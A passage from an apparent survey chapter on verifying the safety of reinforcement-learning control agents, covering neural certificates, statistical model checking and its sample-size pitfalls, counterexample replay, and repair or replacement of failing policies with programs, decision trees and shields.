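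Zhi and colleagues train a neural network as the certificate for a trained policy that receives randomly noisy sensor readings. They first try to prove that the agent is always safe. If that fails, they compute lower and upper bounds on the probability of staying safe forever. If the lower bound is too low to be useful, they compute bounds for a finite horizon instead. They tested the method on four standard control problems. Comparing candidate certificates with simulated results during training made the bounds up to 47.5% tighter.

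Checking the condition on averages in every state is the hard part. Badings, Koops and colleagues check it on a grid with a safety margin in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024). The margin depends on the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how quickly a function can change between nearby points, so a steeper certificate needs a finer grid.

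High safety requirements make certificates very steep. Badings and colleagues want to prove that the agent reaches its goal without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least ρ. In the standard version, the certificate must be at most 1 in starting states and at least 1/(1 − ρ) in unsafe ones. For ρ = 99.9999%, it has to rise from 1 to a million. Their version uses the certificate's logarithm, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. This change and better estimates of the Lipschitz constants allowed them to verify probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

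Their procedure starts with a policy from any common reinforcement-learning algorithm but may change it while looking for a certificate, so the verified agent may differ from the original, as with the spacecraft controllers in the previous section. Both certificate methods also assume that the policy itself has a Lipschitz constant. The cruise-control agent doesn't have one, because it switches abruptly between braking and accelerating.

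Longer tasks remain difficult to verify. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train an agent to cross a set of nine rooms while random noise disturbed its movements. The agent sometimes hit a wall, and their procedure found no guarantee for it. They then divided the task into shorter trips and allowed four hours to find a policy and certificate for each. The proven success probabilities included 75.1% for one trip and 57.7% for another.

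To get a guarantee for a whole route, they multiply the guarantees for its trips. Three trips at 75.1% each would give only 42%. In the runs they plotted, the combined policies never hit a wall, so the true success rate may be much higher. They also proved a tighter bound that accounts for how many steps the agent needs to reach an unsafe state. In one example, it raises the guarantee from 99% to 99.87% with the same certificate.

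Two papers from 2026 extend these ideas. *Training with Hard Constraints* covers systems that change continuously in time, and certifies either a given controller or one trained alongside its certificate. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues show how to obtain a certificate from a policy's value function, the expected future rewards that reinforcement-learning algorithms already estimate. With a suitable reward, the value function yields a valid certificate if the policy meets its specification with probability 1 and does so quickly enough on average. The theory includes continuous environments, but Abate and colleagues tested it only on small grids, where they could calculate the values by solving equations. The theory also doesn't apply to an agent with a small but unavoidable risk, such as the one in the corridor.

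## Using simulation or a learned model when exact verification is out of reach

The proofs and bounds above require an environment model that a verifier can analyse. A developer who has only a simulator can still run the trained agent in it many times and count the failures. This method, called statistical model checking, estimates a probability from random runs and attaches a confidence level to the result (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024, *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*). It uses little memory, and the amount doesn't grow with the number of states in the environment.

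### How many runs a claim needs

If an agent fails with probability *p* and the runs are independent, it gets through *n* runs without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose a developer wants to claim a failure probability of at most 0.03 with 95% confidence. There must be enough runs that an agent with a failure probability above 0.03 would get through all of them at most 5% of the time:

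$$0.97^n\le 0.05\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.97}\approx 98.4.$$

So 99 runs without a failure support the claim. For small probabilities, the required number is close to 3/*p*, so supporting a failure probability of at most one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. If each run simulates an hour of driving, that is about 340 years of driving. Marzari and colleagues list rare failures over long horizons as an open problem in the field.

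The 95% confidence level means that an agent riskier than claimed passes the test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of being safe.

The test also rejects many agents that are safe enough. The always-slow agent in the corridor has a risk of 0.0199, but it has only a 14% chance of completing 99 runs without a crash. A longer test can allow some crashes and still support the same claim, with at most one crash in 157 runs or at most two in 208. To give the always-slow agent an 80% chance of passing, the developer needs about 1,600 runs and can allow up to 36 crashes.

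The developer has to choose the length of the test in advance. Suppose the developer plans 99 runs, sees one crash, and extends the test to 157 runs in the hope of seeing no more. An agent with a crash risk of 0.03 per run would pass this extended test 7.5% of the time, so passing gives only 92.5% confidence that the risk is below 0.03.

To estimate the failure probability instead of testing a threshold, the developer can use Hoeffding's inequality. It limits the chance that the observed share of failures $\hat p$ is off by ε or more:

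$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for *n* gives

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 runs for an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. Researchers call such a result probably approximately correct (PAC) because it is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Budde and colleagues consider Hoeffding's inequality wasteful for probabilities and recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of failures and needs about 9,700 runs for the same precision. Neither number of runs is enough for rare failures. If the agent never fails in 18,445 runs, Hoeffding's inequality still allows a failure probability of 0.01, although the no-failure formula gives a bound of about 0.00016 from the same runs.

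### Intervals that are too narrow

Budde and colleagues found that many statistical model checkers use methods that are wrong more often than their stated error rates allow. The textbook method for calculating a confidence interval assumes that the error in the estimate follows a normal distribution, and it bases the interval's width on the variation in the sample. If no run fails, the sample has no variation and the interval contains only zero. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, so with samples of that size, the "95%" interval misses the agent's true failure probability at least 37% of the time.

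This can easily happen in practice. *PyDSMC*, by Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, presents a tool that tests agents in any simulator with the standard Gymnasium interface, without a formal model. (Timo Gros is not the Gross who developed COOL-MC.) The tool uses the normal method by default, but a setting switches it to sound methods. With the default, in an example where an agent had to cross a grid with moving obstacles, the tool reached its target precision after only 1,000 runs and gave a collision probability of 0.0, with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0. A thousand runs without a collision support only an upper bound of 0.3%.

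The same agent reached its goal in only 49% of runs, because it often stood still until time ran out.

Another common mistake is to recalculate the interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. Budde and colleagues explain that this is unsound even with the Clopper–Pearson interval, because the width depends on the results so far. The test is therefore more likely to stop when the results happen to be misleading. A sound alternative is to allot part of the permitted error to a rough first estimate, then use that estimate to set the number of further runs.

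Statistical model checking also requires each simulated run to end. To check "no crash within 1,000 steps", the simulator stops after 1,000 steps. To check "no crash ever", it can stop only when the agent has crashed or reached a state from which it can no longer crash, such as the exit of the corridor. A car that follows another indefinitely may never reach such a state, so the method can support only claims about a finite number of steps.

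### Testing many agents and keeping one that passes

Developers rarely train just one agent. They may train 100 with different random seeds or settings, put each through 99 runs, and keep one that never fails. Suppose all 100 have a failure probability of 0.03. Each passes with probability 0.97⁹⁹ ≈ 0.049, so about five pass on average, and the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-0.049)^{100}\approx 0.993.$$

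The procedure is thus almost certain to produce an agent with a clean record, even if no candidate is better than the limit.

The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of candidates. Each test may then be wrong with probability 0.05/100 = 0.0005, which requires

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.0005}{\ln 0.97}\approx 249.5,$$

or 250 runs per candidate. The chance that any unsafe candidate passes is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is 0.05. This holds even if all the candidates face the same simulated situations. The number of runs grows slowly with the number of candidates, and a million candidates would need only 552 runs each. But the count has to include every agent tested, including those the developer discarded.

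Alternatively, the developer can use one set of runs to choose an agent and a fresh set to test it. The test then needs only 99 runs, because its results played no part in the choice. If the agent fails and the developer tests another, the correction applies again.

Retraining an agent until it passes creates the same problem, and nobody knows in advance how many attempts there will be. The developer can allow an error of 0.025 for the first attempt, half that for the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 0.05. With a limit of 0.03 on the failure probability, the first agent must then complete 122 runs without a failure, the second 144, and each later one about 23 more than the last.

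### A study of racing agents

In *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (2022), Gros, Hermanns and colleagues tested agents on Racetrack, a simplified driving task in which a car moves on a grid and must reach the goal line without hitting a wall. At each step the agent can change the car's speed by one unit in each direction, but on the slippery road the change has no effect 20% of the time. The agents were networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained by deep Q-learning. Gros and colleagues estimated, to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, the probability of a crash when the car starts from a standstill in each cell of the track.

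On the smallest of three tracks, crash probabilities were mostly below 0.1. On the other two, they exceeded 0.5 over large parts of the track, although these were the agents with the highest returns in training. In a stress test on one of the larger tracks, the road was more slippery than in training and attempts to change speed failed half the time. Under these conditions, the agent matched the best possible policy only near the goal.

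The training curves did not show these weaknesses. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, one agent's average return rose slightly, but its chance of reaching the goal from an area near the start fell below 0.25. On a ring-shaped track, agents whose training runs always began at the starting line learned to use only the lower route and performed badly in the upper part. Starting the runs at random places fixed this.

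The study also shows that simulation's main advantage over building the whole Markov chain is that it scales better to large environments. Gros and colleagues enlarged one track until the environment had almost 150 million states, about 85 times as many as in the largest chain that COOL-MC checked. The number of runs needed per starting cell barely increased. The time per cell grew only in proportion to the size of the map, because longer tracks take longer to drive. Agents of middling quality needed the most runs, because the outcome varies most when crashing and succeeding are about equally likely. The whole scaling study, which tested every cell on every map, still took 158,377 processing hours.

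The 95% applies to each cell separately. On a track with 500 starting cells, we can expect up to 25 of the intervals to miss the true value. For 95% confidence in all 500 at once, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 49,500 runs per cell instead of 18,445. The number of runs in the study also varied with the results, so the software evidently applied a stopping rule during the test. If it used the simple rule that Budde and colleagues criticise, the real confidence is lower than stated.

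### Situations the simulator rarely or never produces

A bound from simulation applies to the average risk over the starting states and disturbances that the simulator draws at random, whereas Bacci and Parker's bounds hold for every starting state in a given set. Suppose a simulated car starts dangerously close to the one ahead in 1% of runs, and the agent always crashes from there but never otherwise. Its average risk is 0.01, so it meets a limit of 0.03. But if 10% of real drives begin that way, it will crash in 10% of them.

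More generally, write *p*(*s*) for the probability that a simulated run starts in state *s*, *q*(*s*) for the probability that a real one does, and *F*(*s*) for the probability of failure from there. If no state is more than *c* times as likely in reality as in the simulator, then

$$\sum_s q(s)F(s)\le c\sum_s p(s)F(s).$$

With *c* = 2, a simulated bound of 0.03 becomes 0.06. If the simulator never draws a particular starting state, no finite *c* exists, and the agent could fail from that state every time without affecting the test result.

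Gros and colleagues partly avoided this problem by testing each starting cell separately, so averaging could not obscure poor results from one cell. But they always started the car at a standstill, so the results don't cover a car that is already moving when the agent takes over. All these figures also depend on the simulator moving the car correctly. If its transition probabilities are wrong, the error bound for inaccurate models from the section on preparing the environment model also applies.

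### Learning a small model around a trained policy

Counting failures gives one number but no model in which to look for causes or ask further questions. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees*, build such a model from data. They start with a policy trained by any method in an environment whose transition probabilities are unknown. They run the policy, record what happens, and train a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network that compresses its input into a short code. The result has three main parts:

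- an encoder that turns each continuous state into a string of bits
- a model of the rewards and of the probabilities of moving from one string to another
- a distilled policy, which imitates the original but sees only the string.

In the experiments, the strings had 9 to 16 bits, giving between 512 and 65,536 possible states, few enough for a model checker such as Storm. The encoder copies labels such as "unsafe" directly into the string, so a safe state and an unsafe one never share a string. Training such a model can fail. On cart-pole, one version of the encoder used only two strings for all situations. Delgrange and colleagues prevented this by training more often on transitions that the model had neglected.

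The model is only useful if it behaves like the environment. To measure the difference, Delgrange and colleagues define a transition loss *L*. For a single step, this is the largest error in the probability that the model gives to any set of next strings, and *L* is its average over the steps the distilled policy takes in the long run. Nobody can calculate *L* directly without knowing the environment. Instead, they run the distilled policy for *T* steps and calculate

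$$\hat L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big[1-\bar P(\bar s_{t+1}\mid \bar s_t,\bar a_t)\Big],$$

where $\bar P$ is the probability that the model gave to the string that actually came next. On average, this estimate is never below *L*. Hoeffding's inequality again gives the sample size: with *T* ≥ ln(4/δ)/(2ε²), the estimate is within ε of its long-run average with probability at least 1 − δ. The experiments used ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, which takes about 33,400 steps.

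Each further step can add another error of *L* on average, discounted by γ. The model's failure probability therefore differs from the real one, on average, by at most

$$\gamma L+\gamma^2L+\gamma^3L+\dots=\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}.$$

Both probabilities are discounted, so with γ = 0.99 a failure 100 steps away counts for only 0.37 of an immediate one.

With this discount factor, the bound is 99 times the loss, so a useful bound of 0.01 requires a loss of about 0.0001. The measured losses were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, which gives a bound of at least 19.8. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. Delgrange and colleagues write that the measured losses themselves bound the difference, but their theorem implies this only if γ is at most 0.5.

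The models may be much more accurate than these estimates imply, because the estimate counts the environment's own randomness as error. For a slow step, a perfect model of the corridor gives a probability of 0.99 to advancing and 0.01 to crashing, so the estimate averages 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198, although the true loss is zero. Multiplying this by 99 still gives a bound of nearly 2.

Three limits would remain even if the loss were tiny. First, the guarantee covers the distilled policy, so a developer who relies on it must deploy that policy instead of the original. In the experiments, the distilled policies eventually earned about as much reward as the originals, but similar reward does not ensure similar safety. Second, the guarantee holds only if the environment keeps returning the agent to the same range of states, as happens when episodes restart. Third, the bound is an average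 over the states the distilled policy visits. An average error of 0.01 could mean a completely wrong answer in 1% of visits, and the moments just before a rare accident could all fall within that 1%.

For estimating a single failure probability, counting failures is therefore a better use of the same data. If the 33,400 steps make up 334 runs of 100 steps and none of the runs fails, then with 95% confidence the policy that made them has a failure probability of at most 0.9% per run. The learned model is more useful for finding where a policy fails, which the developer can then confirm in the simulator. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) presents a successor that distils policies up to ten times faster and generally learns more accurate models. It also uses these models for a simple analysis of the time until failure.

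### Generating scenarios near the edge of known safe behaviour

In June 2026, Prashant and Easwaran, in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, combined sampling with further training. Their method also compresses states with a variational autoencoder, but it doesn't model how one state leads to another. It works as follows:

1. Run the trained policy 1,000 times and label each run safe or unsafe.
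2. Fit two boundaries in the compressed space, a strict one around states that look clearly safe and a looser one around states that might be.
3. Calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation.
4. Generate states that lie between the two boundaries.
5. Train the agent further, starting either from these states or from ordinary starting states that lead to them. Then calculate the bounds again.

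The bounds rest on a theorem from an area of optimisation called the scenario approach. If *k* of *N* sampled runs violate the constraint and the boundary has *d* adjustable parameters, then with confidence 1 − δ the violation probability is at most any ε that satisfies

$$\binom{k+d-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\delta.$$

With one parameter and no violations, this reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ, the formula that gave 99 runs. Like testing many agents, adding parameters weakens the bound, because a flexible boundary can fit the sample by chance. With 1,000 runs, no violations and 99.9% confidence, the bound is about 0.007 for one parameter and 0.02 for ten.

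Prashant and Easwaran tested the method on cart-pole and on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The table shows their lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation, with a stated confidence of 99.9%. The last three columns compare ways of continuing training for another 100,000 episodes.

| Task | After first training | Their method | Adversarial training | Ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
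| Ant | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.20 to 0.45 |
| Cart-pole | 0.21 to 0.48 | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.21 to 0.43 |

The targeted training narrowed the bounds the most, and average reward rose as well. But an agent that may violate its safety constraint in 15% or 18% of runs is far from safe enough for most physical systems.

The upper bounds may also be too low. Prashant and Easwaran calculated them with a shorter formula, which they present as a consequence of the theorem. For one parameter and no violations, the formula as printed gives a bound of zero, but the theorem gives 0.007. For ten parameters and 100 violations in 1,000 runs, the formula gives about 0.15 and the theorem gives roughly 0.2. It is safer to calculate the bound from the theorem.

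"Probably approximately safe" means that, with high confidence, violations are rare among runs like those in the sample. Prashant and Easwaran assume that every starting state is safe and that the sampled runs are representative of those in deployment. The generated states help prepare the agent for situations it seldom met in training, but they don't extend the guarantee to those situations. If the real robot starts in different positions or walks on a different surface, the violation probability could exceed the upper bound.

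## Repairing, replacing or simplifying an agent that fails

The right response to a verification run that ends without a proof depends on whether the agent is unsafe, the verifier's regions were too coarse, or the verifier ran out of time or memory. Retraining an agent because of a false alarm wastes effort and may make it worse. If the agent really does crash, a finer analysis will only confirm that.

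### Replaying a counterexample

A verifier that groups states into regions usually reports a failure as a path of regions and actions ending in an unsafe state. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, check such a path in two stages:

1. They ignore the policy and look for real states that would follow the path if the agent took the listed actions. If there are none, the path is a false alarm, because the abstraction allows movements that the environment does not.
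2. If there is a real path, they run the policy in each of its states. If the policy ever picks a different action, this path is also a false alarm. If it picks the listed action every time, the agent is unsafe.

In cruise control, suppose one region covers all gaps from 0.5 to 50 metres at a closing speed of 8 metres per second. The verifier can then produce a path that starts at 50 metres and crashes from 0.5 metres on the next step. A real car's gap would shrink by only 0.8 metres per step, so the path fails at the first stage. The boxes in the section on unlimited-time proofs caused the other kind of false alarm, because they allowed the agent to accelerate at a gap where the network brakes.

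A false alarm means only that the replayed path does not end in a crash, and another real path with the same actions still might. Vinzent and colleagues prove that, in environments with finitely many states, their method still reaches the right answer if it keeps refining the regions and repeating the check.

When the environment is random, a counterexample is a set of paths whose total probability exceeds the threshold. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016) explains that such a counterexample can be false only if the abstraction overstates the probability of at least one path. For example, if an abstraction of the corridor leaves out the agent's speed, it has to use a crash probability of 0.05 at A, which alone exceeds a threshold of 0.03. For the always-slow agent, the real probability at A is 0.01 and the total risk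 is 0.0199, so the agent passes once the abstraction includes its speed.

A verification run that times out may leave no path to replay. The developer can still search for a real failure, either by simulating many runs or by using the network's gradients to look for inputs that trigger a bad action. Neither search can prove that there is no failure. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022), a complete verifier found 2,126 violations on a set of collision checks, while a gradient search found only 1,421.

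Simulation can miss rare failures. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examined a cart-pole policy with a nearly perfect average score. The policy failed within 200 steps from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 0.01% chance of finding such a failure.

| Result of the diagnosis | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No real path follows the listed actions | The regions misrepresent the environment | Refine the regions |
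| A real path exists, but the policy acts differently | The regions misrepresent the policy | Split the region where the policy's action changes |
| The policy follows the path to an unsafe state | The agent is unsafe | Exclude the starting state or change the agent |
| The run timed out and no search finds a failure | Safety is still unknown | Allow more time, or verify a smaller starting region or shorter horizon |

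### Refining the regions or restricting the starting states

Refining the regions does not change the policy, so if the next run succeeds, the proof covers the original agent. Vinzent and colleagues choose the new boundaries from the failed replay. If the network brakes at a gap of 30 metres but accelerates at 41, they can separate the two states by testing whether the gap is below 41 metres. They then add a corresponding test for each earlier step of the path. If the gap shrinks by 0.8 metres per step, the test for one step earlier is whether the gap is below 41.8 metres.

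In the 2023 experiments, this was the only approach that proved any policy safe, although a general-purpose model checker was sometimes better at finding unsafe paths. The amount of computation can grow quickly, because each new yes-or-no question can double the number of regions.

If the agent really fails from some starting states, the developer can exclude them from the claim. For the cruise-control car that needs 32 metres to brake, this means excluding all smaller gaps. To find the usable part of a starting region, König and colleagues split the starting positions of a simulated car into 16,384 intervals and verified each one separately. Before any retraining, their policies provably reached the goal from 55.7% of the intervals on average.

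*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a spacecraft-docking controller that failed in 4.4% of simulated runs that started on a circle 130 metres from the target. The controller still passed verification, without any changes, for the chosen starting region. Such a proof is useful only if something prevents the agent from starting outside that region.

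### Training many agents and keeping those that pass

Two training runs with different random seeds can produce agents with similar scores but different faults, so a developer can train many agents, verify them all and discard those that fail. Amir and colleagues did this for a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. Seven laser sensors measure the distance to obstacles, and a network with two layers of 16 neurons chooses whether to go forward, turn left or turn right.

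The study covered 780 agents, 260 from each of three algorithms, all of which had reached the target in at least 96% of training runs. Three of the six checks tested whether the robot would ever drive into an obstacle on its next step when it could have turned instead. The other three tested whether it could get stuck turning on the spot, either alternating left and right or going in full circles.

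| Training algorithm | Passed all collision checks | Never alternates left and right forever | Passed all six checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double deep Q-learning | 0 of 260 | 0 of 260 | 0 of 260 |
| Reinforce | 4 of 260 | 115 of 260 | 0 of 260 |
| PPO | 24 of 260 | 45 of 260 | 2 of 260 |

Only 2 of the 780 agents (about 0.26%) passed every check. At PPO's rate of 2 in 260, a developer would have to train about 390 agents independently for a 95% chance of getting at least one that passes. Most checks took seconds or minutes, but those for full circles usually took hours, and 9.6% of all checks reached the 12-hour limit. These timeouts did not affect the final count, because each of the other 778 agents was confirmed to violate at least one property.

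The verifier considers every combination of sensor readings in a specified range, including some that the robot may rarely meet, so the low pass rate does not mean that the other agents crash often. But tests on the physical robot confirmed that agents with violations could collide or get stuck.

Passing the checks also doesn't establish that a robot is safe over a whole journey. They cover between 1 and 12 decisions and don't use a full model of the environment. The collision checks assume an obstacle in one direction and free space in the others, so they don't cover a robot driving into a corner.

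Selection does not change the agent, so whatever the verifier proved still holds for the deployed agent. Unlike the result of a simulation test, the proof needs no correction for the number of candidates. But the proof does not cover later versions of the same agent. Amir and colleagues saved each agent at five points in training and found that some lost a property they had satisfied earlier. This happened in 21 cases with double deep Q-learning, 10 with Reinforce and 1 with PPO.

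Usefulness can also be a criterion for selecting an agent. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi (2023) reports that one of the two successful agents would move forward with an obstacle just over 0.42 metres ahead, while the other needed 0.88 metres. The more cautious agent might never reach a target close to a wall.

Constrained training can raise the share of agents that pass verification. Corsi trained 60 agents with ordinary PPO and 60 with a Lagrangian method that penalised three kinds of wasted movement, such as turning back and forth. None of the ordinary agents provably avoided any of the three. Of the constrained agents, 38 provably avoided the first kind, 41 the second and 34 the third. The constrained agents also succeeded more often in training, at about 95% compared with 87%. The penalties concerned efficiency rather than collisions, so the result does not show that the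 same training would produce more collision-free agents.

### Retraining where the policy fails

If no agent passes, the developer can identify the situations in which an agent goes wrong and train it further on them. The mapping tools that Marzari and colleagues compare can help identify these situations. On cart-pole, the approximate tools found about 76% of the unsafe inputs in 2 to 32 seconds. On a task in which one aircraft joins another in formation, PREMAP found 79% in 11 minutes, and RF-ProVe found 90% in about one minute, with an error of 0.3%.

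These maps are good enough to choose training examples but not to certify an agent, since they can miss a quarter of the unsafe inputs. They also don't show how often the agent will meet these inputs. The agent could spend half its time in a region that makes up 1% of the map, or never enter it. And because the tools examine single decisions, they miss mistakes that lead to a crash only several steps later.

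For those mistakes, the developer has to start retraining from a point early enough for the agent to recover. Suppose a car is 12 metres behind another and closing in at 4 metres per second. If it accelerates for one second, the gap shrinks to 7.5 metres and the closing speed rises to 5 metres per second. The car will then crash two seconds later even if it brakes the whole time. Practising from any point after the acceleration can't teach the agent to avoid the crash. It needs to practise from the original 12-metre gap, where braking would have left 4 metres between the cars.

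Kresse and colleagues tried retraining cruise-control agents. In one set of tests, they knew the losing set, which contains every state from which a crash is unavoidable. They retrained each agent on its failures mixed with examples of its safe behaviour, and verified it again after every round. All the agents in this set of tests eventually passed verification.

The results were worse when the method was given only the states that counted as a crash. After another 200,000 training steps with the tool STLGym, some agents earned much less reward, and every agent crashed at least once in simulation. The losing set has a simple formula for cruise control, but computing it exactly for a more complicated system may be impractical or impossible.

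Retraining can change the network's behaviour everywhere, so even states that were safe before need a new proof. There is also no general guarantee that repeated retraining and verification will produce an agent that passes. The next section covers methods that make verification a regular part of training.

### Repairing only the actions that cause the failure

In November 2026, Kresse and colleagues introduced ReachECO, a method that changes an agent's actions only where the proof fails. It requires a controller that divides the state space into a finite number of boxes, called cells, and always takes the same action within a cell. Their controllers are networks trained by gradient descent that convert exactly into digital circuits. ReachECO works as follows:

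1. Starting from the initial states, compute the regions that the system can reach, one step at a time.
2. If the chosen action in some region could lead to an unsafe state, look for another action that avoids it.
3. If there is none, go back one step and look for an earlier change that keeps the system safe up to and including the step that failed.
4. Turn the safe alternatives into constraints on the actions in the cells involved.
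5. Use a solver to find one action per cell that satisfies all the constraints so far, preferably close to the original action.
6. Update the controller and repeat the reachability calculation from the earliest step that the change affects.

For the car that accelerates 12 metres behind another, the calculation finds the crash in the third second. Starting to brake in the second or third second is too late, so ReachECO goes back to the first second and replaces acceleration with braking.

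ReachECO has to go back because blocking the last action before the crash would not help. Step 5 is needed because fixing two failures may require different actions in the same cell. If the solver finds no action that satisfies both sets of constraints, ReachECO looks for changes at earlier steps.

ReachECO ends with a proof for a chosen horizon, a proof for unlimited time, or no result. Any proof covers the repaired controller, because the reachability calculation must succeed after the last change. Kresse and colleagues also prove that ReachECO will find a repair if one exists within the precision of its regions, provided it tries every available action and the solver has enough time.

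They tested nine controllers, and all nine ended with a proof.

| Task | Proved safe | Cells changed | Average reward before and after | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 of 5 | 8% to 13% on average | 2,434 → 3,861 | 2 to 19 s on average |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 of 3 | 0, 5 and 3,309 cells | 2.99 → 2.99; 3.07 → 3.07; 3.00 → 3.06 | 15 to 65 min |
| Car avoiding two obstacles | 1 of 1 | 39 cells | Not reported | 42 s |

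Reward did not fall on either task for which it was reported. In cruise control it rose substantially, plausibly because crashes had reduced the original agents' reward. The cruise-control proofs cover unlimited time, and the docking proofs cover every run until the spacecraft docks. Even the largest docking repair changed less than 0.001% of the cells.

ReachECO's repairs also changed less of the controller than retraining did. In cruise control, when both methods were given the losing set, ReachECO changed about 8% of the cells, while retraining the same type of controller changed about 97%.

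ReachECO repairs a controller without first establishing whether the failure is real. The original controller for the obstacle task had no unsafe run in 1,000 simulations, and simulated cars almost never visited some of the cells that ReachECO changed. The repair may have removed a rare crash or only prevented a false alarm. Either way, the repaired controller has a proof, but the developer doesn't learn whether the original was unsafe.

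The main restriction is that the controller must divide its inputs into such cells. An ordinary neural network does not, so a developer would have to train a suitable controller first. Kresse and colleagues also repaired an ordinary network with an older patching method, REASSURE, which changed only 1.2% of its behaviour. But their verifier could not process the patched network, so that repair has no proof. All three tasks have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues consider systems with more variables the most important remaining challenge. Repairs that require going back many steps can also take a great deal of computation.

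### Replacing the network with a short program

A developer can also use the network as a teacher for a simpler policy that is easier to verify. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, did this with short programs. For a pendulum that must stay upright, one program consists of a single formula:

$$\text{action}=-12.05\,\eta-5.87\,\omega,$$

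where η is the pendulum's angle and ω is its angular velocity. The method finds and verifies such programs as follows:

1. Adjust the numbers in the formula so that the program imitates the network in simulation, with a large penalty for reaching unsafe states.
2. Search for a barrier certificate that proves the program safe from all the starting states.
3. If the search fails, try again with a smaller set of starting states.
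4. When a program passes, store it with the region that its certificate covers.
5. Repeat the process for starting states that no certificate covers yet, then combine the programs with "if" statements.

With a stricter limit of 23 degrees on the pendulum's angle, the result had three formulas, each with its own region. The process may never finish, because the regions can keep shrinking, but it succeeded on all 15 test systems, including a line of eight cars with 16 state variables. Finding and verifying a program took between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes.

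On every system, the programs took longer to reach a steady state than the network with a shield. On cart-pole, they needed an average of 1,913 steps, compared with 681. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the network and using the program as its shield. The network acts if the predicted next state is within a certified region, and otherwise the program takes over.

The pendulum network failed in 60 of 1,000 simulated runs without the shield and in none with it. The shield intervened only 65 times. The proof covers the program or the combination of network and shield, but not the network alone.

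A program that imitates an unsafe network can copy its unsafe behaviour. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) therefore improves a failed program by maximising the environment's reward from the starting states where it failed. The method repeats this until the verifier finds no more counterexamples, so the final program has its own proof of safety.

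### Replacing the network with a decision tree

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of tests, each comparing one variable with a fixed number, such as "is the gap below 20 metres?" Each action therefore applies to a box-shaped set of states. A verifier can split its regions exactly along the sides of these boxes, without solving an optimisation problem that contains a neural network. König and colleagues trace this approach to 2018, when Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama extracted trees from networks and proved one tree safe for the first 10 steps of cart-pole.

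VESPA, which König and colleagues published in November 2026, applies targeted retraining to trees trained directly with PPO. When verification fails, VESPA traces the failure back to an earlier region and starts half of the new training episodes there. It then verifies the new tree and keeps it only if the proof covers at least as much as before.

To measure how much the counterexamples help, König and colleagues ran the same loop with ordinary starting states instead. In one task, MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and the requirement was to reach the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. None of the 12 original trees met it. VESPA produced a tree with a complete proof in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 for the ordinary loop. Average reward rose from 84 to 92 with both methods. Most of the improvement therefore came from further training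 and repeated verification, and the counterexamples added a smaller gain.

VESPA was less successful on cart-pole, where the verifier proved no tree safe for all 200 steps. The average number of steps proven safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with at least 85.2 for the ordinary loop. Most VESPA runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory, so the trees may be safe for more steps than it proved.

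The average cart-pole score also fell, from 496 to 423 out of 500 after VESPA, but only to 477 after the ordinary loop. The median after VESPA was still 492, so a minority of trees accounted for most of the loss. König and colleagues suggest that the scores fell because the new training episodes stopped at step 200, while scoring covers 500 steps.

VESPA verifies every new tree, so its proofs apply to the tree that the developer would deploy. A proof about a tree extracted from a network does not cover the network itself.

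## Combining verification with training and shielding

The repairs in the previous section begin after an agent has failed. A developer can also run the verifier throughout training, so that each round of learning uses the results of the last proof attempt. Another option is to train the agent without constraints and add a shield or fallback controller that acts only some of the time.

### Training on boxes of states

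In *Trainify* (2022), Jin, Tian and colleagues objected to training first and verifying later because verification is often inconclusive and finding a fault after training takes a lot of resources. Verification is often inconclusive because verifiers have to overestimate the range of possible behaviour of a network and a nonlinear environment. They also saw no evidence that repeated training and verification makes agents more reliable, since changing a network's weights can affect its behaviour unpredictably. The VESPA results in the previous section weaken this doubt, but only for decision trees.

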